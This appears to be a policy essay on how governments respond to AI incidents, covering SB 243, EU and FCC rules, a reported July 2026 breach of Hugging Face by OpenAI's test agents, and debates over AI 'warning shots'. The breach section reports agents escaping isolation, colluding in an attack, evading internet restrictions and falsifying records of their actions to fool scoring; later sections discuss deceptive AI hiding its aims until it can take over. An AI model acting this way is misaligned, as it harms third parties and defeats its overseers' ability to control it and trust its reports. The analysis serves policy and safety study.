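Critics of incident-driven rules say that legislators respond to the latest scandal but neglect its causes, and SB 243 is a good example. Garcia had complained about the chatbot's addictive design as well as what it said, and an early version of the bill restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, a technique also used in slot machines. Legislators removed that restriction, and the final law addresses conversations about suicide more directly than the features that keep teenagers talking to chatbots for hours.

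The FCC's ruling has similar limits. It covers phone calls but not a fake video of a candidate on social media, and its consent requirement is unlikely to stop criminals who clone a grandchild's voice to steal money. The FCC later proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, but it had still not adopted the rule in September 2024, nearly eight months after the robocalls. Its separate plan to label AI content in political advertisements was also pending that autumn, according to Perkins Coie (2024).

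The EU ban protects only people who can be identified, for example by a face or a name, and excludes fictional characters. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, thinks the identification requirement will make it harder for victims to get protection. A hasty rule can also cover too much. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, warned in April that a ban might punish open-source developers when others misuse their software, even if the developers had taken precautions. The requirement for "reasonable" safeguards partly addresses that concern, though much depends on how regulators interpret it.

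Vergnolle instead asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce what it has, and argues that the Digital Services Act should have helped to prevent the Grok scandal. The EU wrote its new ban in less time than it needed to apply that Act to one company. The Commission opened an investigation of Grok under the Act in January 2026 and had not finished it when the ban began to apply. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, also opened a case in January and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

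Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to write the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission lacked the tools to deal with the problem, and perhaps the determination, so he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. A narrow rule can be easier to enforce, because a regulator can more easily prove that a website makes fake nude images of people than that a platform managed its risks badly. But enforcement still requires staff and a company that the regulator can act against, and several countries had no permanent regulator on the first day of the ban. Kramer's case shows that even a clear violation can end in a fine that the offender refuses to pay.

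The better argument for narrow rules is that institutions can extend them. Congress wrote the 1991 Act long before voice cloning existed and left "artificial" undefined, so the FCC could apply it to AI without new legislation. The EU extended the AI Act's list of banned practices two years after adopting it. SB 243 will be harder to extend if companies build similar features into products that do not meet its definition of a companion chatbot.

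Critics also need to compare a narrow rule with the broader one that would have passed. In California, the broader rule was the bill Newsom vetoed. In Europe, the same package that banned undressing tools delayed wider protections against high-risk AI. A narrow rule is a poor substitute for those protections if it makes their delay easier to accept, and the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the delay and the ban as parts of one success. But nothing in the negotiations suggests that giving up the ban would have saved the wider protections, because the Commission had proposed the delay before the Grok scandal began.

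## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and what governments did next

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a long series of actions without step-by-step instructions. The breach resembled what Birkland calls a focusing event, because it was sudden and suggested worse harm to come, but its victim was a technology company rather than a child or a voter. Over the next four and a half months, members of Congress wrote bills and opened an investigation, and AI companies paused some training. By early December, Congress had not passed a binding law on the safety of advanced AI models.

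### What became public, and when

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The connection to OpenAI was public by 23 July.

The scale of the attack emerged five weeks later, on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, published an independent review. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* summarises the findings. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents also explored ways to falsify records of their actions. The reviewers found that they had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated,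 but described the falsification as small-scale.

Politicians who reacted in July therefore knew about an escaped AI system, while those who reacted in September could also know that hundreds of agents had worked together. But in November, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) still described the attacker as a single agent.

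The breach was alarming because OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company although nobody had told them to. It revealed little new technical ability, since British testers had shown in April that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company's network. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own agents had also left testing environments and broken into other organisations, which made it harder to treat the breach as one company's mistake.

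### Pauses at the companies

The companies acted before Congress did, as they didn't need anyone's permission. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

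On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

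No leading developer announced a pause after the open letter of 2023, but in 2026 two of them paused part of their work within weeks of discovering what their agents had done. For companies, this is good evidence for premise 1, that institutions act mainly after shocks. However, the 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months and for checks by outsiders, whereas the companies in 2026 chose which work to stop and when to resume. They also had a business reason to pause, since a company whose agents attack other firms may have to pay for the damage.

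### Bills written for the breach

On 23 July, three days after OpenAI's discovery, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act: Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, describes its main provisions:

- Developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down.
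- The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.
- Companies would have to report incidents and preserve the records that investigators need.

These provisions closely match the breach, and Stan names it as the trigger. But three days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu and Moran may have had part of the text ready.

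The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is harder to classify because reports disagree about whether they introduced it in June, before the breach, or in July. If it was June, the bill was already in preparation, and the breach can only have affected later versions. Trahan was rewriting the bill in November, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models, and override state laws only where they were weaker. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so strengthening the bill may lose it Republican support. Kahn found a similar pattern in votes after environmental disasters, when sponsors seemed to propose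 stricter bills and moderates voted against them.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed his own shutdown requirement in the Senate, the AI Emergency Button Act. His bill let the companies decide whether to use the switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

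Two months after the Hugging Face breach, Senator Paul was able to block a safety bill by saying that it might burden doctors. The politics had been different in 1938, after the Elixir deaths, when few legislators wanted to argue in public against testing drugs for safety.

### The letter about "warning shots"

Seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, on 15 September. They called the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "warning shots" and asked for legislation before "true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI had gone roughly a week without knowing about the attack, and concluded that Congress could not rely on companies to test their own systems and choose which incidents to report.

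The letter asked leaders to advance dozens of bills that committees had already approved. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* names four of the measures the signatories wanted, and legislators had introduced earlier versions of all four in 2023 or 2024. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make developers publish information about their training data and algorithms, which might help outsiders understand a model but would not prevent an agent from escaping a test. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act is even less relevant to escaped agents. The other two were the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act and the CREATE AI Act. As with the efficacy rule in the 1962 drug law, supporters of these existing proposals now had a better argument for urgency.

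The letter became public on 16 September, the day before the House left for a recess that would last until after the 3 November elections. Johnson had cancelled the last day of votes. A few days earlier, he had told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

### Nineteen days in the Senate

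The most promising bill came from three senators with influence over the outcome: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, who led the Democrats' side of the talks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce it the following week.

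The text was still changing, but Reuters described the main ideas in two reports. According to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers of the most capable models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. A few days later, Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test their products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

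The administration had long wanted to override state laws. In December 2025, after bipartisan opposition had defeated earlier attempts in Congress, President Trump ordered his advisers to draft recommendations for a national AI standard that would do so. In January, Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, would not tell a House committee what the standard would cover. The Senate bill was therefore a compromise that combined new powers over companies with a restriction on the states that many Republicans had wanted before the breach.

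The talks soon lost momentum. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), published a day after Gold's first article, reported that negotiators disagreed about how far to go. By 16 September, the window to act before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the elections. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement and that his committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session between the elections and January.

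Another obstacle was that President Trump seemed unlikely to sign the bill. On 14 September he said the government already had enough power over AI companies. He also called fears about AI a "hoax", FedScoop reports. Senators who supported the bill would be taking a political risk for a measure that might never become law.

### Which event moved the senators

The breach was one of several possible causes of the Senate talks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in the week of 7 September. He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reuters linked the growing alarm in Washington to his resignation. The timing is consistent with that link, since Gold reported the bill's momentum in the same week, more than seven weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

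But Congress normally spends August in recess and returns after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September. Coxon resigned in the first week that most members were back at work. Senators who had been worried since July, or since the review of 26 August, would have had little chance to negotiate a bill before then. That same week, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the breach and the wider allegations about AI's risks. So the delay since July is weak evidence that the breach had influenced no one.

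The bill's contents provide some evidence of causes other than the breach. Cruz said he was working on legislation against "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which have little to do with agents escaping from a test. A general duty to prevent catastrophes fits Coxon's warning better than it fits the breach. But sending government auditors to test models would address the House members' complaint after the breach that companies were checking themselves. CNA cited both the incidents and the researchers' warnings as reasons for the pressure on Congress.

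Gold had reported the momentum two days before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay on 12 September, so the essay cannot have started it. Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models, to leave more time for safety work and independent evaluation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support, and shares in AI companies fell around the world on the following Monday. The essay drew more attention to the issue, but it also provoked Trump to publicly reject new rules, and it may have made a law less likely in the short term.

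The most plausible account is that the breach made warnings about AI harder to dismiss and Coxon's resignation gave senators an occasion to act on them. Researchers had warned about extinction for years, but the 2023 statement had not led to a Senate bill with powers like these.

### A voluntary accord and an older inquiry

On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported the stalemate, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court.

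The accord resembles the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Its promise of an outside auditor goes further than most of those earlier promises and answers part of the House members' complaint. But because the accord is voluntary, a company that fails an audit faces no legal penalty. Opponents of the Senate bill could also point to the accord to argue that the companies were already dealing with the problem.

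The next day a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the breach did not start it, though it may have widened it or made it more urgent. Unlike Congress, the FTC could begin without new legislation, because it already polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

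### The elections and the argument over data centres

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The polls support a narrower conclusion than that of Lau and colleagues, who write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
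| Cygnal, after the elections | What drove people's vote | 1% chose AI |
| NBC News exit poll | How much data centres mattered to people's vote for Congress | 23% said "crucial" and 33% "major" |
| NBC News exit poll | Building a data centre in the voter's community | 76% opposed it |

The exit-poll figures come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, which refers only to data centres. Lau and colleagues describe the question as being about AI and data centres, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) refer to "AI data centers". The difference matters because someone who called data centres crucial may have been worried about electricity prices rather than dangerous models.

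The low and high figures are compatible because a voter can name only one top issue but can treat several as major factors. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal produced the 1% figure, also found that voters wanted Democrats to be tougher on AI companies and data centres. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports this from a discussion a week after the vote. Buchanan's findings suggest that AI policy was popular but few people voted because of it.

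Local ballots gave clearer results. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Reason, writing the day after the vote, counted one more defeat for the opponents than Mills did. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

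Politicians also changed their positions before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. A campaign group found that the state was still issuing some, and officials then shut down the automatic system that was doing so. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the platforms of Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans all included a hard line on data centres. However, Reason notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It argues that the issue no longer set Democrats apart because candidates in both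 parties had turned against data centres.

None of this depended much on the Hugging Face breach. Voters complained about electricity bills, water, jobs and a loss of control. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that people were not angry about "any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was moving too fast for them. Data centres had been a minor issue a year earlier, according to Reason, but became a national one as companies built more of them, without any single dramatic event. Baumgartner and Jones describe this pattern, in which pressure builds up and policy then changes in a burst. The case is some of the best evidence against premise 1, because gradual exposure produced binding local rules while the July shock had produced no federal law. But those rules govern land and buildings, and do not make AI agents safer.

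### Preparing for the next incident

On 19 November, 122 days after OpenAI's discovery, three House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, co-chairs it with Moran and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who organised the September letter. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, notes that seven of the 26 founding members were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The three co-chairs bring the total to 29, including eight Republicans.

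The founders cited the breach and Anthropic's incidents as their reasons for forming the caucus. After a serious AI incident, it will bring together developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and their staff and identify possible policy responses. It will also support existing bills and write new ones. In Kingdon's terms, the founders are trying to have proposals ready before the next policy window opens. This is sensible, since the Senate negotiators lost their chance in September while still arguing over the text. But a caucus is informal and cannot order companies to testify or bring a bill to a vote. It also lacks the budget and permanent staff that, according to Downs, help an institution outlast public attention.

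Plans for the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, are less settled. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a special committee on AI. In November some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their own authority. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee with the House. Democrats expect to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Among outside groups, the business leaders' group Leadership Now Project wants mandatory incident reports, legal liability for harm and government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

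A Democratic majority will make hearings easier to hold, but the president can still veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. On the results so far, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. The caucus's eight Republican members are a start, but they do not show that these majorities are within reach.

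In November Congress was preoccupied with another scandal, over Nvidia's chip sales to China and the conduct of its chief executive. Members of both parties, with support from Johnson and Jeffries, tried to add restrictions on chip exports to the defence bill. They could move quickly because several export bills were already written and Congress passes a defence bill every year.

### The attack on a British ministry

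In late November attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and welfare benefits. The department took some online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the attack had been "enabled using AI tools". His office said only, that same day, that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The government has not identified the attackers or said how they used AI.

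The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, had warned a few days earlier of a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports the agency's view in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. AI had made the attacks faster and cheaper but had not given attackers new abilities. The problem had therefore been growing gradually for nearly three months before an attack on a famous target brought it to the prime minister's attention.

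Burnham responded within days. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) lists an urgent investigation, an expert review at the department, a rapid check of defences across government and a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would require developers to be open about risks and let independent experts monitor them, and would ensure that humans can intervene. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that Amodei quickly endorsed Burnham's position.

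The international proposals do not fit the attack on the ministry very well. As far as anyone has shown, people used AI as a tool in that attack, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Rules that keep humans in control of AI would not stop a human who intends to attack. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which strengthens requirements on important services, is more relevant, but the government had already introduced it in November 2025.

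Burnham had another reason to speak. The day before his appearance, the AI Security Institute, which Sunak's government had founded in 2023, wrote to warn him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it called this view highly uncertain. The letter shows how an organisation created near one peak of attention can influence a government during a later one, as Downs predicted.

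### How far each response got

The table sorts the main responses by the furthest stage they had reached in early December.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Stage | In preparation before the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's investigation | September | Attention | No |
| House letter | 15 September | Attention | The bills it named were |
| FTC inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | Attention | Yes, according to Axios |
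| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Proposal | No earlier draft known |
| FRONTIER Act | June or July | Proposal | Yes, if June is right |
| AI Emergency Button Act | 16 September | Proposal, blocked | No earlier draft known |
| Senate negotiators' bill | September | Proposal, without an agreed text | The limit on state laws was |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November | Proposal | No earlier draft known |
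| Company training pauses | August and September | Adoption, temporary | No |
| White House accord | 29 September | Adoption, voluntary | No earlier draft known |
| House caucus | 19 November | Adoption, without legal power | No earlier plan known |
| British Cabinet committee | 30 November | Adoption | No earlier plan known |

No binding federal measure on the list had been adopted. The issue had received attention and there were proposals, but negotiators disagreed about the content, the elections shortened the time they had, and the president opposed new rules. It is too early to say that Congress will never respond to the breach, since Roosevelt signed the drug law eight and a half months after the first Elixir deaths were reported. Unlike the current president, however, Roosevelt did not publicly oppose the reform.

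Most governments with binding rules on AI had started work on them before the breach. The EU had required the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and a few weeks after the breach it gained the power to fine them. The Illinois legislature had passed its law on outside audits before the attack. California legislators had introduced SB 813, a bill to have independent organisations assess the safety of AI systems, in early 2025. In June, the US government had used its existing export powers to restrict two Anthropic models within days of reports about weak safeguards. After the breach, officials who wanted to act against an AI company most often lacked a law that let them, and Congress could not pass one in the few weeks before its recess.

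## AI safety strategies that count on a warning shot

Some people who want stricter control of AI doubt that governments will impose it until something goes visibly wrong. Their strategy is to draft policies and get to know officials now, then use the attention brought by a warning shot, meaning an alarming incident short of a catastrophe. The House caucus founded after the Hugging Face breach partly follows this plan.

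Counting on a warning shot is attractive because a politician who regulates a danger that exists only in forecasts has to defend the cost without pointing to any harm. After an incident, advocates can ask for a response to a failure everyone has seen, as reformers with stalled bills did after the drug disasters of 1937 and 1961. But the strategy succeeds only if several things go right in sequence.

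### Five conditions

1. An incident happens before the danger becomes irreversible.
2. People notice it and attribute it to AI.
3. Those with the power to reduce the risk respond.
4. Their response deals with the danger.
5. The response lasts.

The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | Without preparation | With preparation |
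|---|---|---|
| 1. In time | 70% | 70% |
| 2. Noticed and attributed to AI | 60% | 70% |
| 3. A response | 50% | 60% |
| 4. The right response | 40% | 70% |
| 5. A lasting response | 60% | 70% |
| All five | 5% | 14% |

Each condition in the first column has at least a 40% chance of being met, but the chance of meeting all five is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 5%. Preparation nearly triples that chance. The largest gain comes at condition 4, because officials in a hurry tend to use a text that already exists. In this example, preparation leaves condition 1 at 70%, so even perfect preparation could not raise the total above that.

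Multiplying probabilities like this can make almost any plan look hopeless, because people rarely give any step a probability near 100%, so each added step lowers the result. The calculation also assumes a single incident. Without preparation, an incident that happens in time has about a 7% chance of meeting the other four conditions. Three such incidents would give a 20% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.928³) if they were independent, but they would not be, since the same president and lobbyists might be there each time.

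AI researchers have made estimates of this kind. Nate Soares, who posts on the forum LessWrong as So8res, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), he argued that governments would waste a warning about AI. Two people who replied gave numerical estimates for the chain.

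Thomas Larsen gave a warning shot less than a 10% chance. If one happened, he thought it 80% likely that AI developers would become more cautious and put more effort into safety, and 70% likely that this would be enough. Multiplying these estimates gives less than 6%. Eli Lifland thought a warning shot 75% likely. He then gave a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would turn a disastrous future into a good one. Multiplying his estimates gives 0.66%, which he considered "pretty high" for a single way of reducing such a risk.

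Larsen and Lifland disagree more about what people would do after a warning shot than about whether one would happen. If we set the probability of a warning shot to 100% in both estimates, Larsen's total rises to 56% and Lifland's only to 0.9%. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered to bet against Larsen's 80%.

### Would a deceptive system give a warning?

Condition 1 fails if the first dangerous AI systems hide their aims until they can win. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher now at Anthropic, expected this in an online exchange that began in December 2020. His argument went roughly as follows:

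1. Training a leading model is so expensive that most AI systems in use will be copies or close relatives of a few models.
2. If one of them is deceptive and its developer misses this during training, the others will probably be deceptive too, with similar aims.
3. Such similar systems could easily cooperate and turn on people all at once.
4. People could not recover from that, and no smaller deception would have warned them.

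Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this required a sudden jump in what the systems could do together, from hardly any successful deception to a well-executed revolt. If their abilities grew steadily, some system would deceive people clumsily and get caught. Another might gamble on a poor plan because its developer was about to replace it. Shah added that humans deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world.

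Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, defended Hubinger's conclusion without assuming a jump. He compared AI systems to a crew planning a mutiny, which keeps quiet until it is strong enough to win, even if its strength grows gradually. AI systems could likewise learn to hide their aims and judge their chances before they could win. Shah accepted this for attempts to take over the world but not for lesser deceptions.

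Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly because they meant different things by "warning shot". Hubinger meant a deployed model causing obvious harm in the real world, while Shah also counted deception that researchers discover in a laboratory. Shah then estimated how likely warnings of different severity were. He assumed that progress would be steady and that developers would not have solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of each harm were doing a significant amount of work.

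| Severity | One of Shah's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot hides dust under the rug, knowing its owner would object | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| Attempted takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

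The Hugging Face breach belongs at the second level, since a person who broke into another company's systems would be committing a crime. It supports Shah's view that AI systems would misbehave noticeably before they could do irreversible harm. But it also supports one of Hubinger's steps. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators for METR and Redwood Research, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents cooperated readily and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. She also thinks they were "not trying very hard to be sneaky". They wanted to fool the software that scored their work, and could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. The breach is therefore weak evidence of how a more patient system would behave.

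*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related argument. An AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. People could then learn the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the chatbot was too stupid to notice the trick and that the solution was a smarter one.

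### Noticing the incident and blaming AI

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a LessWrong post from the summer of 2026, examines condition 2 in more detail. The post shares MIRI's view that superintelligence would kill everyone. It argues that an incident must be sudden, unexpected and vivid, that people must blame AI for it, and that it must make them hostile to further AI development.

Two cyberattacks that did not involve AI show how vividness affects the attention an incident gets. In 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security world. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, and the company shut its pipeline down. The criminals never touched the pipeline's controls, but the shutdown led to fuel shortages, queues and panic buying,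 and the White House became involved. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated but got less attention because it disrupted daily life less.

A pandemic started with AI's help would be vivid enough to serve as a warning shot, but people might never connect it to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with a chatbot's advice might look natural. The AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations or prefer not to search for them. Researchers would also use AI to look for treatments, so the pandemic could make AI more popular.

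Gradual exposure can weaken the effect of even a vivid image. Police drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response, and the press covers robot assaults in Ukraine as defence-industry news. If each step towards armed robots seems only slightly worse than the last, no step may alarm people enough to make them act. The post calls this "frog-boiling", and critics raise the same worry about smooth AI releases.

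Attribution was easy in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI identified its own agents, but getting people to care was harder. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the breach a "red-alert moment" for regulation, but reports that many users of the social network Bluesky responded with hostility. When Sam Altman later visited Congress, reporters asked whether the breach had come up, and he said, "Not really", according to *AI #179 Part 2*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's blog.

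Some legislators did remember the event. In late November, four months after it, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman who had just lost his seat, described a cyberattack by bots acting "without any human intervention" and urged Congress to regulate (CBS News, *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*). He still attributed the attack to AI acting without instructions rather than to criminals using AI.

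### Governments or developers

Soares based his pessimism on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In early 2021 he had advised fellow members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible, to persuade governments to restrict this research as practice for AI. He thought this should be easy, because a pandemic had just killed millions of people and few researchers had a stake in continuing the work. AI, by contrast, has huge commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. By October 2022 the campaign had achieved "approximately nothing". He concluded that governments that had failed to restrict this research would also fail on AI, the harder case.

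Kokotajlo replied that COVID-19 was only one example, and that governments are large and inconsistent and can do a hard thing well after bungling an easier one. He suggested about a 10% chance that they would behave sensibly about AI. Others offered the treaties on chemical weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and the spread of nuclear weapons as better precedents. Kaj Sotala recalled researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". This suggests that AI will be hard to restrict, since many companies and governments want it very much.

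Hubinger and Shah hoped that a warning shot would change the AI companies, and objected to the premise that governments were the audience. Shah expected it to lead to more safety research and make companies more willing to adopt particular safety techniques. Larsen also thought researchers would be easier to influence than politicians.

So far they have been right that companies would act first. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work, while Congress has passed no binding law. But if a warning shot changes only the companies, conditions 4 and 5 depend on the firms that caused the incident, and a competitor that has had no accident may not change at all.

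### COVID-19 as the favourite analogy

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* estimates that the pandemic caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths. It says society has done "surprisingly little" to protect itself against another, but the record is more mixed.

| Subject | Gained | Lost or never achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Effective mRNA vaccines within a year | The US health department cancelled 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025 |
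| Money | The World Bank set up a Pandemic Fund in 2022 | Congress did not fund President Biden's five-year plan, which would have cost about $88 billion |
| Monitoring and powers | A national American system for detecting viruses in sewage | More than half of the US states limited the powers of health officials |
| International rules | Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 | They left the rules on sharing viruses and vaccines for later, and the United States quit the WHO in January 2026 |
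| Gain-of-function research | A wider American review policy in 2024 and a pause in federal funding of the riskiest work in 2025 | No global ban |

The table shows a different failure from the one Soares described. Governments mounted an enormous response to COVID-19, so condition 3 held. They did much less to prevent the next pandemic and reversed some of their gains, so the analogy is better evidence about conditions 4 and 5. A government might likewise spend billions on cleaning up after an AI disaster without restricting the research that led to it.

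The facts of Soares's own example have also changed since he wrote. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The government had already paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges the American change in a note but points out that there has been almost no global coordination. A five-year delay may be acceptable for virus research, but it would be far too long if AI advances as fast as Soares and Yudkowsky fear.

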